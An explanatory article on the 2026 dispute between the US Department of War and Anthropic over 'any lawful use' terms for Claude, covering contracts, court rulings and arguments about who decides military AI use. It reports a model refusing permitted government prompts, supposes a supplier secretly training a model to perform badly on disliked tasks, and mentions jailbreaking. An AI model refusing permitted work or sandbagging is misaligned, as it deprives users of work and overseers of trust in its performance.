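# Who decides whether technology firms do military AI work: national interest, company ethics and employee conscience

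## AI contracts with the military and the 2026 dispute over their terms

Through military AI contracts, governments buy artificial intelligence from private firms for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The firms that build the most capable systems sell mainly to civilians, and some of them restrict what military customers may do with their products. In early 2026, such restrictions led to a public dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without a human decision. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products and declared the company a risk to national security. The same dispute can arise in any democracy that buys AI from private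 suppliers, because it concerns who decides how the military uses the technology.

The US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon, has used the name Department of War since September 2025.

### What armed forces buy

Most of what the military buys from these firms is access to general-purpose models of the kind that office workers and programmers use. A large language model such as Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok learns patterns from very large collections of text and then writes, analyses or programs on request. Engineers call a model an agent when it is connected to other software and can carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. "Frontier" models are the most advanced at a given time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, reports that the military uses Claude for intelligence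 analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also lists modelling and simulation.

As of April 2026, no frontier model was publicly known to run inside a weapon that picks its own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But the models do work close to the use of force. The Pentagon's classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 lists seven flagship projects, one of which is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain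 is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Staff use a platform called GenAI.mil for unclassified work. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported that it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. Two months later the department began giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok through GenAI.mil, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. On classified networks, a model often sits inside another company's software, such as the data firm Palantir's Maven Smart System. Anthropic therefore dealt with the department partly through the companies that ran the platforms, and it was those companies that agreed to Anthropic's terms of use.

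On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though that sum is not guaranteed. They are prototype agreements, a flexible form of contract that, according to The Decoder, falls outside the standard federal procurement rules. More than 400 pages of the paperwork, many of them heavily redacted, became public in September 2026 after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the firms agreed to build prototypes for purposes including warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. Less is publicly known about the agreements that followed. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" of the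 contracts behind the deals it announced on May 1, 2026.

### How a model differs from a missile

Frontier models come out of a civilian business, whereas a missile maker builds to a military specification, sells to governments and hands over a finished object. The CDAO calls its approach "commercial-first", and military contracts can be a small part of a supplier's revenue. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while its revenue, by Congressional Research Service figures, was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May. A firm in that position can afford to lose the contract. Civilians may also have the better tools. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription.

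The military also needs the supplier's cooperation for as long as it wants to stay current, because new models appear every few months. Under the January memorandum, a supplier's ability to deliver its latest model within 30 days of public release is a primary criterion for buying.

How much control the supplier keeps between deliveries depends on who runs the system. Anthropic keeps very little, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After it hands a model to the department or a contractor, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model stays as delivered. To update it, Anthropic trains a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before it goes into use. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026),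 OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates and can change.

Developers also shape how a model can be used by training it to decline certain requests, and they can add filters that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Anthropic offers national security customers dedicated models called Claude Gov. Monitoring software on these models records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

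A model is easier to replace than a missile in one respect, because software that calls on one model can often call on another. The January memorandum instructs program managers to insist on systems whose components they can swap. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Claude to other firms' models, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent reports that he called relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of one's view of the dispute with Anthropic. The official's complaint about slow government systems is a reason for caution about his other claim, that the transition has "been great".

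### Usage policies and "any lawful use"

A usage policy is a supplier's written rules on what customers may do with its AI. The policy that Anthropic applied to the Department of War in January 2026 was looser than its commercial one, permitting analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not directly see what the department did with Claude.

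The department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In a human-supervised system, an operator can watch the attack and halt it, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected. Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely; Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons now in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. Mass domestic surveillance means gathering and analysing information on a country's own residents at large scale, without suspicion of any one of them. Anthropic did not object to lawful intelligence work against foreign targets.

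An "any lawful use" term, also worded as "all lawful purposes" or "any lawful government purpose", lets the military use a product for whatever the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. In practice, this differs from a contract with the supplier's own limits only when the supplier would forbid a lawful use, so the term's effect depends on what the law covers. The law leaves considerable room for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 sets up an approval process and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can meet the judgment standard by deciding where and when to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models, though it does require the department to report changes to the directive and any deployment of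 lethal autonomous weapons. The two companies read the law on surveillance differently. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. OpenAI said the department made clear in their talks that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

### The appeal to the national interest

Officials who invoke the national interest make two claims. The first is that AI will change warfare within a decade, that rival powers are racing to exploit it, and that troops with older or more restricted tools will be at a disadvantage. In his January memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth even ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. The second claim is that the president and his appointees, rather than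 suppliers, judge what security requires. Both claims have opponents. Amodei agrees that democracies need AI for their defence but denies that the two uses he excluded would serve it. Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against their company's deal with the Pentagon. In Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, blamed the fight on Congress's failure to set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. Other countries have their own interests to weigh. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models for all customers for more than two weeks, which reportedly renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

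### From the July 2025 contract to Google's agreement

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic won its two-year agreement in July 2025. The two restrictions were already in force by then, and the department saw no security risk in them. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they applied, after 18 months of vetting. In August the company agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

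The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause that would let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. From December 4, Amodei and Michael exchanged arguments and draft language by email, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

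In a memorandum on January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any department contract for AI services. He also required the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in the same month, and press reports linked Claude to the operation. Citing such reports, the Congressional Research Service traces the demand for "all lawful purposes" to the department's worry over Anthropic's questions about the military's use of Claude. If those questions concerned the raid, this explanation fits the dates poorly, because the department had made its demand of Anthropic the previous autumn. The court record does contain a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor about Claude's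 use in some operation. Michael later cited the remark as a grievance. Before the break, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

By mid-February xAI had accepted the new term. A senior official told Axios that OpenAI and Google would do the same, though people familiar with those talks were less sure (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

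Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If Anthropic had not accepted "all lawful uses" by then, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and would stop it from working with any federal agency or any partner of the department. He warned that the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require firms to prioritize defence orders, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

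Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree but would help with a smooth handover if the department chose another provider. Some members of Congress asked the department to postpone the deadline.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and went further, forbidding any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The General Services Administration and the government's personnel office cut off access to Claude that day, and the Treasury and other agencies followed within the week.

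OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the same Friday and published parts of it the next day. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and also contains language that OpenAI regards as protecting its own red lines, the uses it will not permit. On March 2 the parties added a passage on domestic surveillance. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

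Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and the letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Michael had sent Amodei another email about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but it did not lead to an agreement. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. The department had made the designation under two statutes, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One has since ruled for Anthropic. The other, an appeals court, ruled against it, and by late November the full court had not said whether it would rehear the case.

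On April 27, Google amended its existing contract so that the department could run Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which made its terms looser than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The military was still using Claude at that point, almost two months after the designation. On May 1, the department announced agreements for its classified networks with a group of technology companies, eight by Warren's count, that did not include Anthropic.

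### What the dispute leaves open

Amodei wrote in his refusal that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over those decisions. Both men agreed that the department should make them, but they disagreed about whether a supplier that bars certain uses of its product is setting an ordinary term of sale or interfering with command. Both positions need a fuller examination than they got in February.

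If the decision belongs to elected government, it could rest with the executive, which signs the contracts, or with the legislature, which has so far written very few rules for military AI. The letter that Google employees signed against their employer's deal also raises the question of whether workers have a say once the firm has agreed. People in other countries have no vote in any of this, though some of them are the subjects of the intelligence and targeting work.

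Other questions are at least partly factual, such as whether a given contract makes the country that signs it safer, why firms have accepted some military work and refused other work, and whether a refusal changes much when a competitor signs on the same day. The designation of Anthropic also raises the legal question of how far a government may go against a firm that rejects its terms, beyond buying from someone else.

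## The view that elected government decides and firms supply every lawful use

Supporters of the "any lawful use" term think only the law and the chain of command should limit how the military uses a product it has bought. They argue that voters can remove the officials who decide on the use of force but not the executives who sell the tools, that commanders need tools they can count on to keep working, and that firms that prospered under a state's protection owe it their help. These reasons are not equally strong, and some justify less than the term requires.

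### Accountability to voters

In the January memorandum that made the term general policy, the Department of War justified it by the need for speed and hardly mentioned democracy. The instruction appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Elsewhere, the department told officials to remove whatever slows the adoption of AI and to approach risks "as if we were at war". On this reasoning, a usage policy is one more delay. But legal review and weapons testing also cause delays, so the need for speed cannot determine which delays a democracy should accept.

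The argument about who decides became prominent on February 27 with two social media posts, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced in full. Trump wrote that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and to the leaders he appoints. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

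This is a serious argument, despite the insults that surrounded it. When a state kills people or spies on them, it acts in its citizens' name, and the citizens need some way to punish those who decide badly. They can vote out a president, who can dismiss a secretary, but they cannot vote out a company executive such as Dario Amodei. If a company's terms determine whether a lawful operation goes ahead, the decision rests with someone who doesn't answer to the public for it, however wise that person may be. The argument applies whichever party governs. A supplier with large sales in a rival country could use the same freedom to stay out of a war that most voters support.

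Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, a company that makes drones and other weapons. Angelo (2026) reports in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that Luckey believes a defence company that adds its own criteria to the law's when choosing customers is opting for a "corporatocracy", in which its executives would have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". His own rule is to sell to anyone the US government allows, whoever is president. Leamer (2026) argues from precedent in a *Washington Times* opinion column that the military bought radar, jet engines and GPS, and none of them came with "corporate veto power over military use". GPS is an odd example, because the military developed it and still runs it. Commercial software, which is closer to what Anthropic sells, usually comes with licence terms.

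Luckey also argues, more practically, that planners face a "patchwork" if every supplier may write its own limits. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he imagines them checking each operation against five companies' different rules. A further problem, which he does not raise, is that only a handful of firms build frontier models. If all of them barred the same use, the military would have no other supplier, and the firms' policies would have the effect of a law that no legislature had passed. In 2026, however, Anthropic's main competitors all accepted the department's term.

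In the same interview, Luckey also said that someone could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies" by negotiating more tactfully. That fits badly with the rest of what he said. If he is right, the limits themselves were tolerable, and the problem was how Anthropic asked for them.

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a real veto comes from a meeting on December 4, 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. An officer who must call a supplier before acting shares the decision with that supplier. But the call was a way to relax a restriction in an emergency, and a rule without exceptions would have required no calls. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in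 operational decisions.

A veto also requires that the buyer cannot get the same thing elsewhere. "We don't need it," Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, and by September the department had moved most of its classified work to other models. If the buyer can work around a refusal in a few months, the seller can influence the price and timing of an operation but cannot decide whether it happens.

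### Officers, suppliers and the right to be wrong

Political scientists developed the theory behind these statements to explain the relationship between elected civilians and their own officers, rather than between governments and firms. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that the best safeguard against a politically ambitious army is a professional officer corps. Politicians choose the goals and leave officers free to run military affairs. In return, officers stay out of politics and carry out the politicians' policy. He called this "objective" civilian control, as opposed to the "subjective" kind, in which one civilian faction tries to make the army its own.

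Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) describes the same relationship as one between an employer and an agent who knows more about the job. The agent can "work", by doing what the civilians want, or "shirk", by pursuing their own preferences, and the civilians decide how closely to watch and how hard to punish. Feaver holds that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. Officers may understand better how dangerous an operation is, and they should explain the danger to civilians, but only civilians may decide how much danger the country will accept, because only they answer to the people who will bear it. An officer who quietly blocks a foolish but lawful policy has wronged the voters, even if the officer turns out to be right.

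This claim applies most strongly to Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet do that work reliably, and that the proposed limits arose from how "these particular models behave". That is an expert's estimate of a risk, and on Feaver's reasoning the department may listen to it, disagree and go ahead. This reasoning is harder to apply to the restriction on surveillance, because Anthropic objected partly on the basis of what citizens are entitled to, and neither side can claim special expertise on that question.

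However, officers owe obedience for reasons that do not apply to a software company. They hold the state's weapons, so their disobedience can threaten the government. They have also sworn an oath and accepted military law, which makes disobeying a lawful order a crime. Anthropic commands no troops, has taken no oath and earns most of its money from civilians. After it refused the new term, the department still had all its weapons and all its other suppliers.

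Feaver's model applies to firms better than Huntington's does, since economists first built models of that type for employers, insurers and other parties to contracts. But in a contract, shirking means failing to do what one has agreed to do. Anthropic's two restrictions predated its agreement, and in February it declined a new term, which is no more shirking than a graduate's refusal of an officer's commission. The right to be wrong is a right against subordinates, and the department had not yet shown that a supplier is a subordinate.

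The comparison with soldiers also raises a problem for the department. A soldier's duty to obey lawful orders resembles "any lawful use", but a soldier must also refuse a plainly criminal order. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has no chance to refuse such a use.

The theory does apply to suppliers during an operation. Once troops rely on a model, a supplier that interrupted it, or secretly trained it to perform badly at tasks the company disliked, would override the commander as a disobedient officer does. The District Court found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

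Former civilian heads of the armed services and retired senior officers, who have long experience of civilian control, backed Anthropic rather than the department in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Their brief was one of fifteen supporting the company, while one outside brief supported the government. Those briefs concerned the exclusion of Claude, though, and someone can oppose that penalty while agreeing that suppliers should not set limits.

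### Depending on a tool that its maker can change

The government made a different argument in the D.C. Circuit on May 19, 2026. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". On this argument, even if the government could tolerate today's two restrictions, a company that has claimed the right to add limits may add more, perhaps in the middle of a war.

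Judge Gregory Katsas did not think it was enough to answer that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it has delivered it. He said at the hearing that the military will need a new model within months, and that this model "will be totally different from the AI of today". Anthropic's training shapes what each new model will and won't do. The department can test the result, but nobody can fully predict how such a system will behave. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

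Katsas and Rao formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's September ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Katsas's opinion relies heavily on this reasoning. He described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles that one of the company's founders said include "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". A model trained this way might decline a task that no contract mentions. Katsas added that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing things that government users asked for, and that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. He wrote that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

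The opinion identifies a real weakness in buying from any AI company, but it is less convincing as a reason to single one out. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. Every developer shapes its models by training and replaces them often. OpenAI also keeps control of the safety software around its models, yet the department signed with OpenAI. The department could reply that OpenAI has promised to allow all lawful purposes, whereas Anthropic has not. That distinction is sensible, but it means the government's worry was about trust and had little to do with the technology.

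The record only modestly supports the fear of new restrictions. The government most often cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the models that Anthropic offers for national security work. During the contract talks, the company's list of restrictions got shorter, and Amodei confirmed to the department that the company had no objection to the operation in question. But Swingle was talking about the future, and a company whose stated purpose is to limit the dangers of AI could well discover a new one. A contract that fixed the restrictions for its whole term would have dealt with the legal part of the problem, but not the part that comes from training, which would remain with Anthropic or any other supplier.

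The department's conduct shows that the dependence was real, at least for a time. In March, Michael said on television that the military would keep using Claude beyond the six-month phase-out if a sensitive operation needed it. This also shows that officials trusted the model enough to leave it in place during a conflict.

The government can depend less on one company's policies by requiring swappable components, as the January memorandum does, and by buying from several suppliers at once. An opinion piece from Fox News goes further and recommends that the government own its core defence algorithms and train a permanent staff of AI engineers with security clearances. That would end the problem if the government could keep up with the private laboratories. The experience of the official who found his home subscription twelve times faster than his tools at work gives some reason to doubt that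 it could.

### What firms owe the country

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue for this view on grounds of duty in *The Technological Republic* (2025). In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary of the book, which drew 32 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026). The first point in Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief* is that the technology industry has a "moral debt" to the United States, because the industry could not have grown up without the country, and that its engineers therefore have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Karp and Zamiska complain that the industry's best people have spent decades on apps and social media instead, and the summary adds that "free email is not enough".

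The claim that American technology firms owe their country a debt has good historical support. The Pentagon paid for the network that grew into the internet, and the military was the main early customer for the microchip. The firms still depend on the country's courts, universities and navy. Philosophers call the underlying idea the principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from a shared effort should do their part when their turn comes. On this view, a company that enjoys protection while others do the dangerous work is a free rider.

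But even if companies owe their country a debt, they don't necessarily have to meet it through military work. They also contribute by paying taxes and obeying the law, and Karp and Zamiska would have to explain why that isn't enough. Even if firms must take part in defence, it doesn't follow that they must accept every lawful use. Anthropic had taken part for well over a year when the dispute came to a head, and Amodei agrees that democracies need AI to defend themselves. He could accept the first of the 22 points and still refuse the department's term. A debt to the country is also different from a debt to the officials currently running it, who may be mistaken about what it needs.

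The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials set up, has a narrower version that avoids some of these problems. In this version, the duty comes from choosing to become a military supplier. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, which accompanied the only outside brief on the government's side, O'Neill (2026) says Anthropic wants to be "the future of American power right up until American power asks something of it". She argues that a company that sells into the defence market and calls itself indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its product. This is more persuasive than Palantir's version because people who take on a role do take on its duties. However, Anthropic took on the role on stated terms, which the department accepted. If entering the market creates obligations, they are presumably the ones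 both sides knew about at the time.

Luckey's and Karp's companies sell to the military, so both men would gain from a rule that obliges firms to serve it or that drives away competitors with scruples. This is a reason to check their arguments carefully, as it would be for Anthropic's, but not to dismiss them.

### The executive is only part of a democracy

In the argument from accountability, a decision by the president and his appointees counts as a decision by the people. Under the US Constitution, the president commands the armed forces, but Congress raises and funds them and makes the rules that govern them. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) accordingly lists three candidates for setting the limits on military AI: the executive, the companies and Congress.

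"Any lawful use" respects this division in principle, because Congress can narrow what is lawful whenever it likes, but in practice the executive decides much of what the term covers. For instance, the main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department wrote and can rewrite. Hegseth's January memorandum also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not in statute. A supplier that signs the term therefore agrees in advance to uses that the department does not yet permit itself. Anthropic could have objected that new permissions might appear after the contract was signed, just as fairly as the government objected to Anthropic that new restrictions might.

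Voters also have less control than the argument assumes. They cannot judge contracts that the department keeps secret. Trump is in his second term and cannot run again, and Hegseth holds an appointed office, although the Senate confirmed him. AI defence contractors have also given generously to elected officials, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), so some executives who want politicians to decide help to fund those politicians' campaigns.

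Defenders of the department's position can reasonably reply that these faults are reasons for Congress to act or for the department to publish more, but they don't give Anthropic a mandate. An imperfectly accountable president is still more accountable than a chief executive whom no citizen chose. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) trusts neither side but partly agrees. It says the Pentagon's job is to fight as well as it can within the law. It also proposes new legal limits on military activities that the public finds unacceptable, and stronger protections for companies in government procurement.

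Judges have shown similar restraint. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Federal judges are unelected, and the panel preferred to leave this choice to officials closer to the voters.

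The objection thus succeeds against Trump's and Hegseth's version, in which whatever the department wants is what the people have decided, but not against the weaker claim that companies should not make public policy on the use of force. However, a company can decline to sell something without claiming to make policy for anyone else.

### Directing force and compelling supply

Even a perfectly democratic government decides only how its forces use the resources they have. Whether a private company must supply those resources is a separate question. In a market economy, armies normally get what they need by offering a price and terms that a supplier accepts.

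Many on the government's side accept this distinction between declining to sell and selling with conditions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute's response to the California ruling, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may criticize the government "and decline its business". But he objects to a company enjoying "the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems" while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If suppliers won't honour the old arrangement, Leamer proposes that the Pentagon find others that will.

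Thayer prefers a company that stays away to one that helps with most tasks but sets conditions, because he thinks uncertainty can endanger an operation even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Planners can arrange to do without a company that stays away. If it sells with conditions, they may build a system around its product and learn too late that an important use is excluded. This is a fair worry about vague conditions. "Mass surveillance", for example, has no agreed boundary, so the two sides might interpret it differently at a critical moment. The worry is weaker when both sides understand a condition in the same way, because planners can assign the excluded task to another product from the beginning.

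Others would go further and say the distinction matters little. Democracies sometimes compel people to contribute to their defence. They have drafted soldiers, and the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, gives the US government some power over companies. If an elected legislature may send a 19-year-old to war, it is hard to see why it should not be able to compel a software company to contribute.

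The reply shows that compulsion can be democratic, but democracies compel people by passing a statute that sets out who must do what. American draft laws have also exempted conscientious objectors. A department that infers the same duty from its own contract policy has skipped the legislation that made conscription legitimate. The Defense Production Act may already cover a demand for an AI model without its maker's restrictions, but that is a legal question, and Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead.

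That choice affects how much Thayer's concession matters. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or, as Bot Mutiny quotes her, "risk being designated a national security threat". The majority answered that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that reading, a company can still safely refuse all sales to the military, but one that has already sold to it and then rejects a new condition may also lose its work for the department's other contractors.

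## The view that a firm may limit what its technology is used for

Even the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the military. Anthropic's position needs more justification, because the company sold to the military but excluded two uses. A firm can give three grounds for such a limit: its product will fail at the task, a seller may decline any terms it dislikes, or the use is wrong even if the law permits it. These grounds support different limits, and the government has a different answer to each.

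### Reliability, freedom of contract and conscience

A maker has usually tested its product more than anyone else and knows of failures that the buyer has not yet seen. A limit based on reliability lapses if the product improves enough. Poor reliability may also justify only a warning, not a refusal. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a military helicopter could escape liability for its design if the government had approved the design, the helicopter matched it, and the maker had warned of dangers that only it knew about. By analogy, an AI supplier does its duty by giving the warning, and the buyer may then take the risk. But the risk also falls on people who had no part in that decision, such as a farmer whom a weapon mistakes for a fighter. A maker that refuses for the farmer's sake is making a moral claim as well as a technical one.

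Under freedom of contract, a firm needs no reason to limit how its technology is used. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time". An agency buying commercial software under the ordinary federal rules starts from the seller's standard terms, including the usage policy, and often has to pay for wider rights. The prototype agreements of July 2025 fall outside those rules and contain whatever the parties negotiate, so the department was free to ask for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic was free to refuse. Suppliers may lose some of this freedom. Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the General Services Administration has drafted a clause for civilian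 agencies that would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's own policies.

This ground protects refusals made for bad reasons as well as good ones, so it shows only that Anthropic could refuse. An appeal to conscience is meant to show that it should have. It rests on the claims that anyone who knowingly supplies the means for a serious wrong shares responsibility for it, and that a legal use can still be seriously wrong. This ground needs the most defending, because the firm sets its own moral judgment against that of an elected government.

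### What Amodei argued and what he conceded

Amodei gave different grounds for the two red lines in his statement of February 26. On fully autonomous weapons he relied mainly on reliability, writing that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough". He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and did not call them wrong. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the models reliable enough, but that the department had not accepted. He added that because these weapons cannot exercise the judgment of trained soldiers, they need oversight and guardrails that do not exist yet. Both problems might be solved in time, so this red line may be temporary. He made a moral argument in only one sentence, where he declined to supply a product that endangers "America's warfighters and civilians".

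He objects to mass domestic surveillance on grounds of conscience rather than reliability, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He worries that the models would do the work well, assembling scattered and individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that some of this is currently legal. The objection would grow stronger as the models improved, so the department could not expect this red line to lapse.

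Amodei's statement relies implicitly on freedom of contract. He wrote that the two uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts, and that choosing contractors is the department's "prerogative". He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also left military decisions to the department and offered to help with a handover, insisting only on refusing the two uses.

He also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had never delayed the military's adoption of Claude. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, defence officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for deploying autonomous weapons quickly, and objected mainly to a private company dictating terms. If both accounts are complete, the two sides disagreed about uses that neither wanted.

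The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. He reports that in the last days of the talks the department gave way on much of the wording but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. Mowshowitz openly sympathizes with Anthropic and relies partly on private sources. If he is right, the surveillance restriction would have blocked an option the department wanted to keep.

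### How a supplier can enforce a limit

A contract gives the supplier a legal right that is slow to enforce. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a firm that disputes the government's conduct generally has to keep performing and claim money later. Prototype agreements fall outside the law that governs those disputes, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. The supplier may be able to end the contract, but by then the misuse has happened, and withdrawal also takes the model away from every legitimate user. The supplier also has to find out about the breach, which Anthropic could not do on its own.

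Training a model to refuse certain requests limits it at the moment of use, wherever it is deployed. But the model has little information about the purpose of a request. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gives an example in *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*. If AI agents replaced the tax agency's staff, an agent ordered to audit someone might have no way to detect that an official had picked the person for political reasons, whereas a human auditor might learn this from the news. Users can also "jailbreak" a model by wording requests to get past its training. One reader replied to Barak that jailbreaking would be perfectly legal for the department unless the contract ruled it out.

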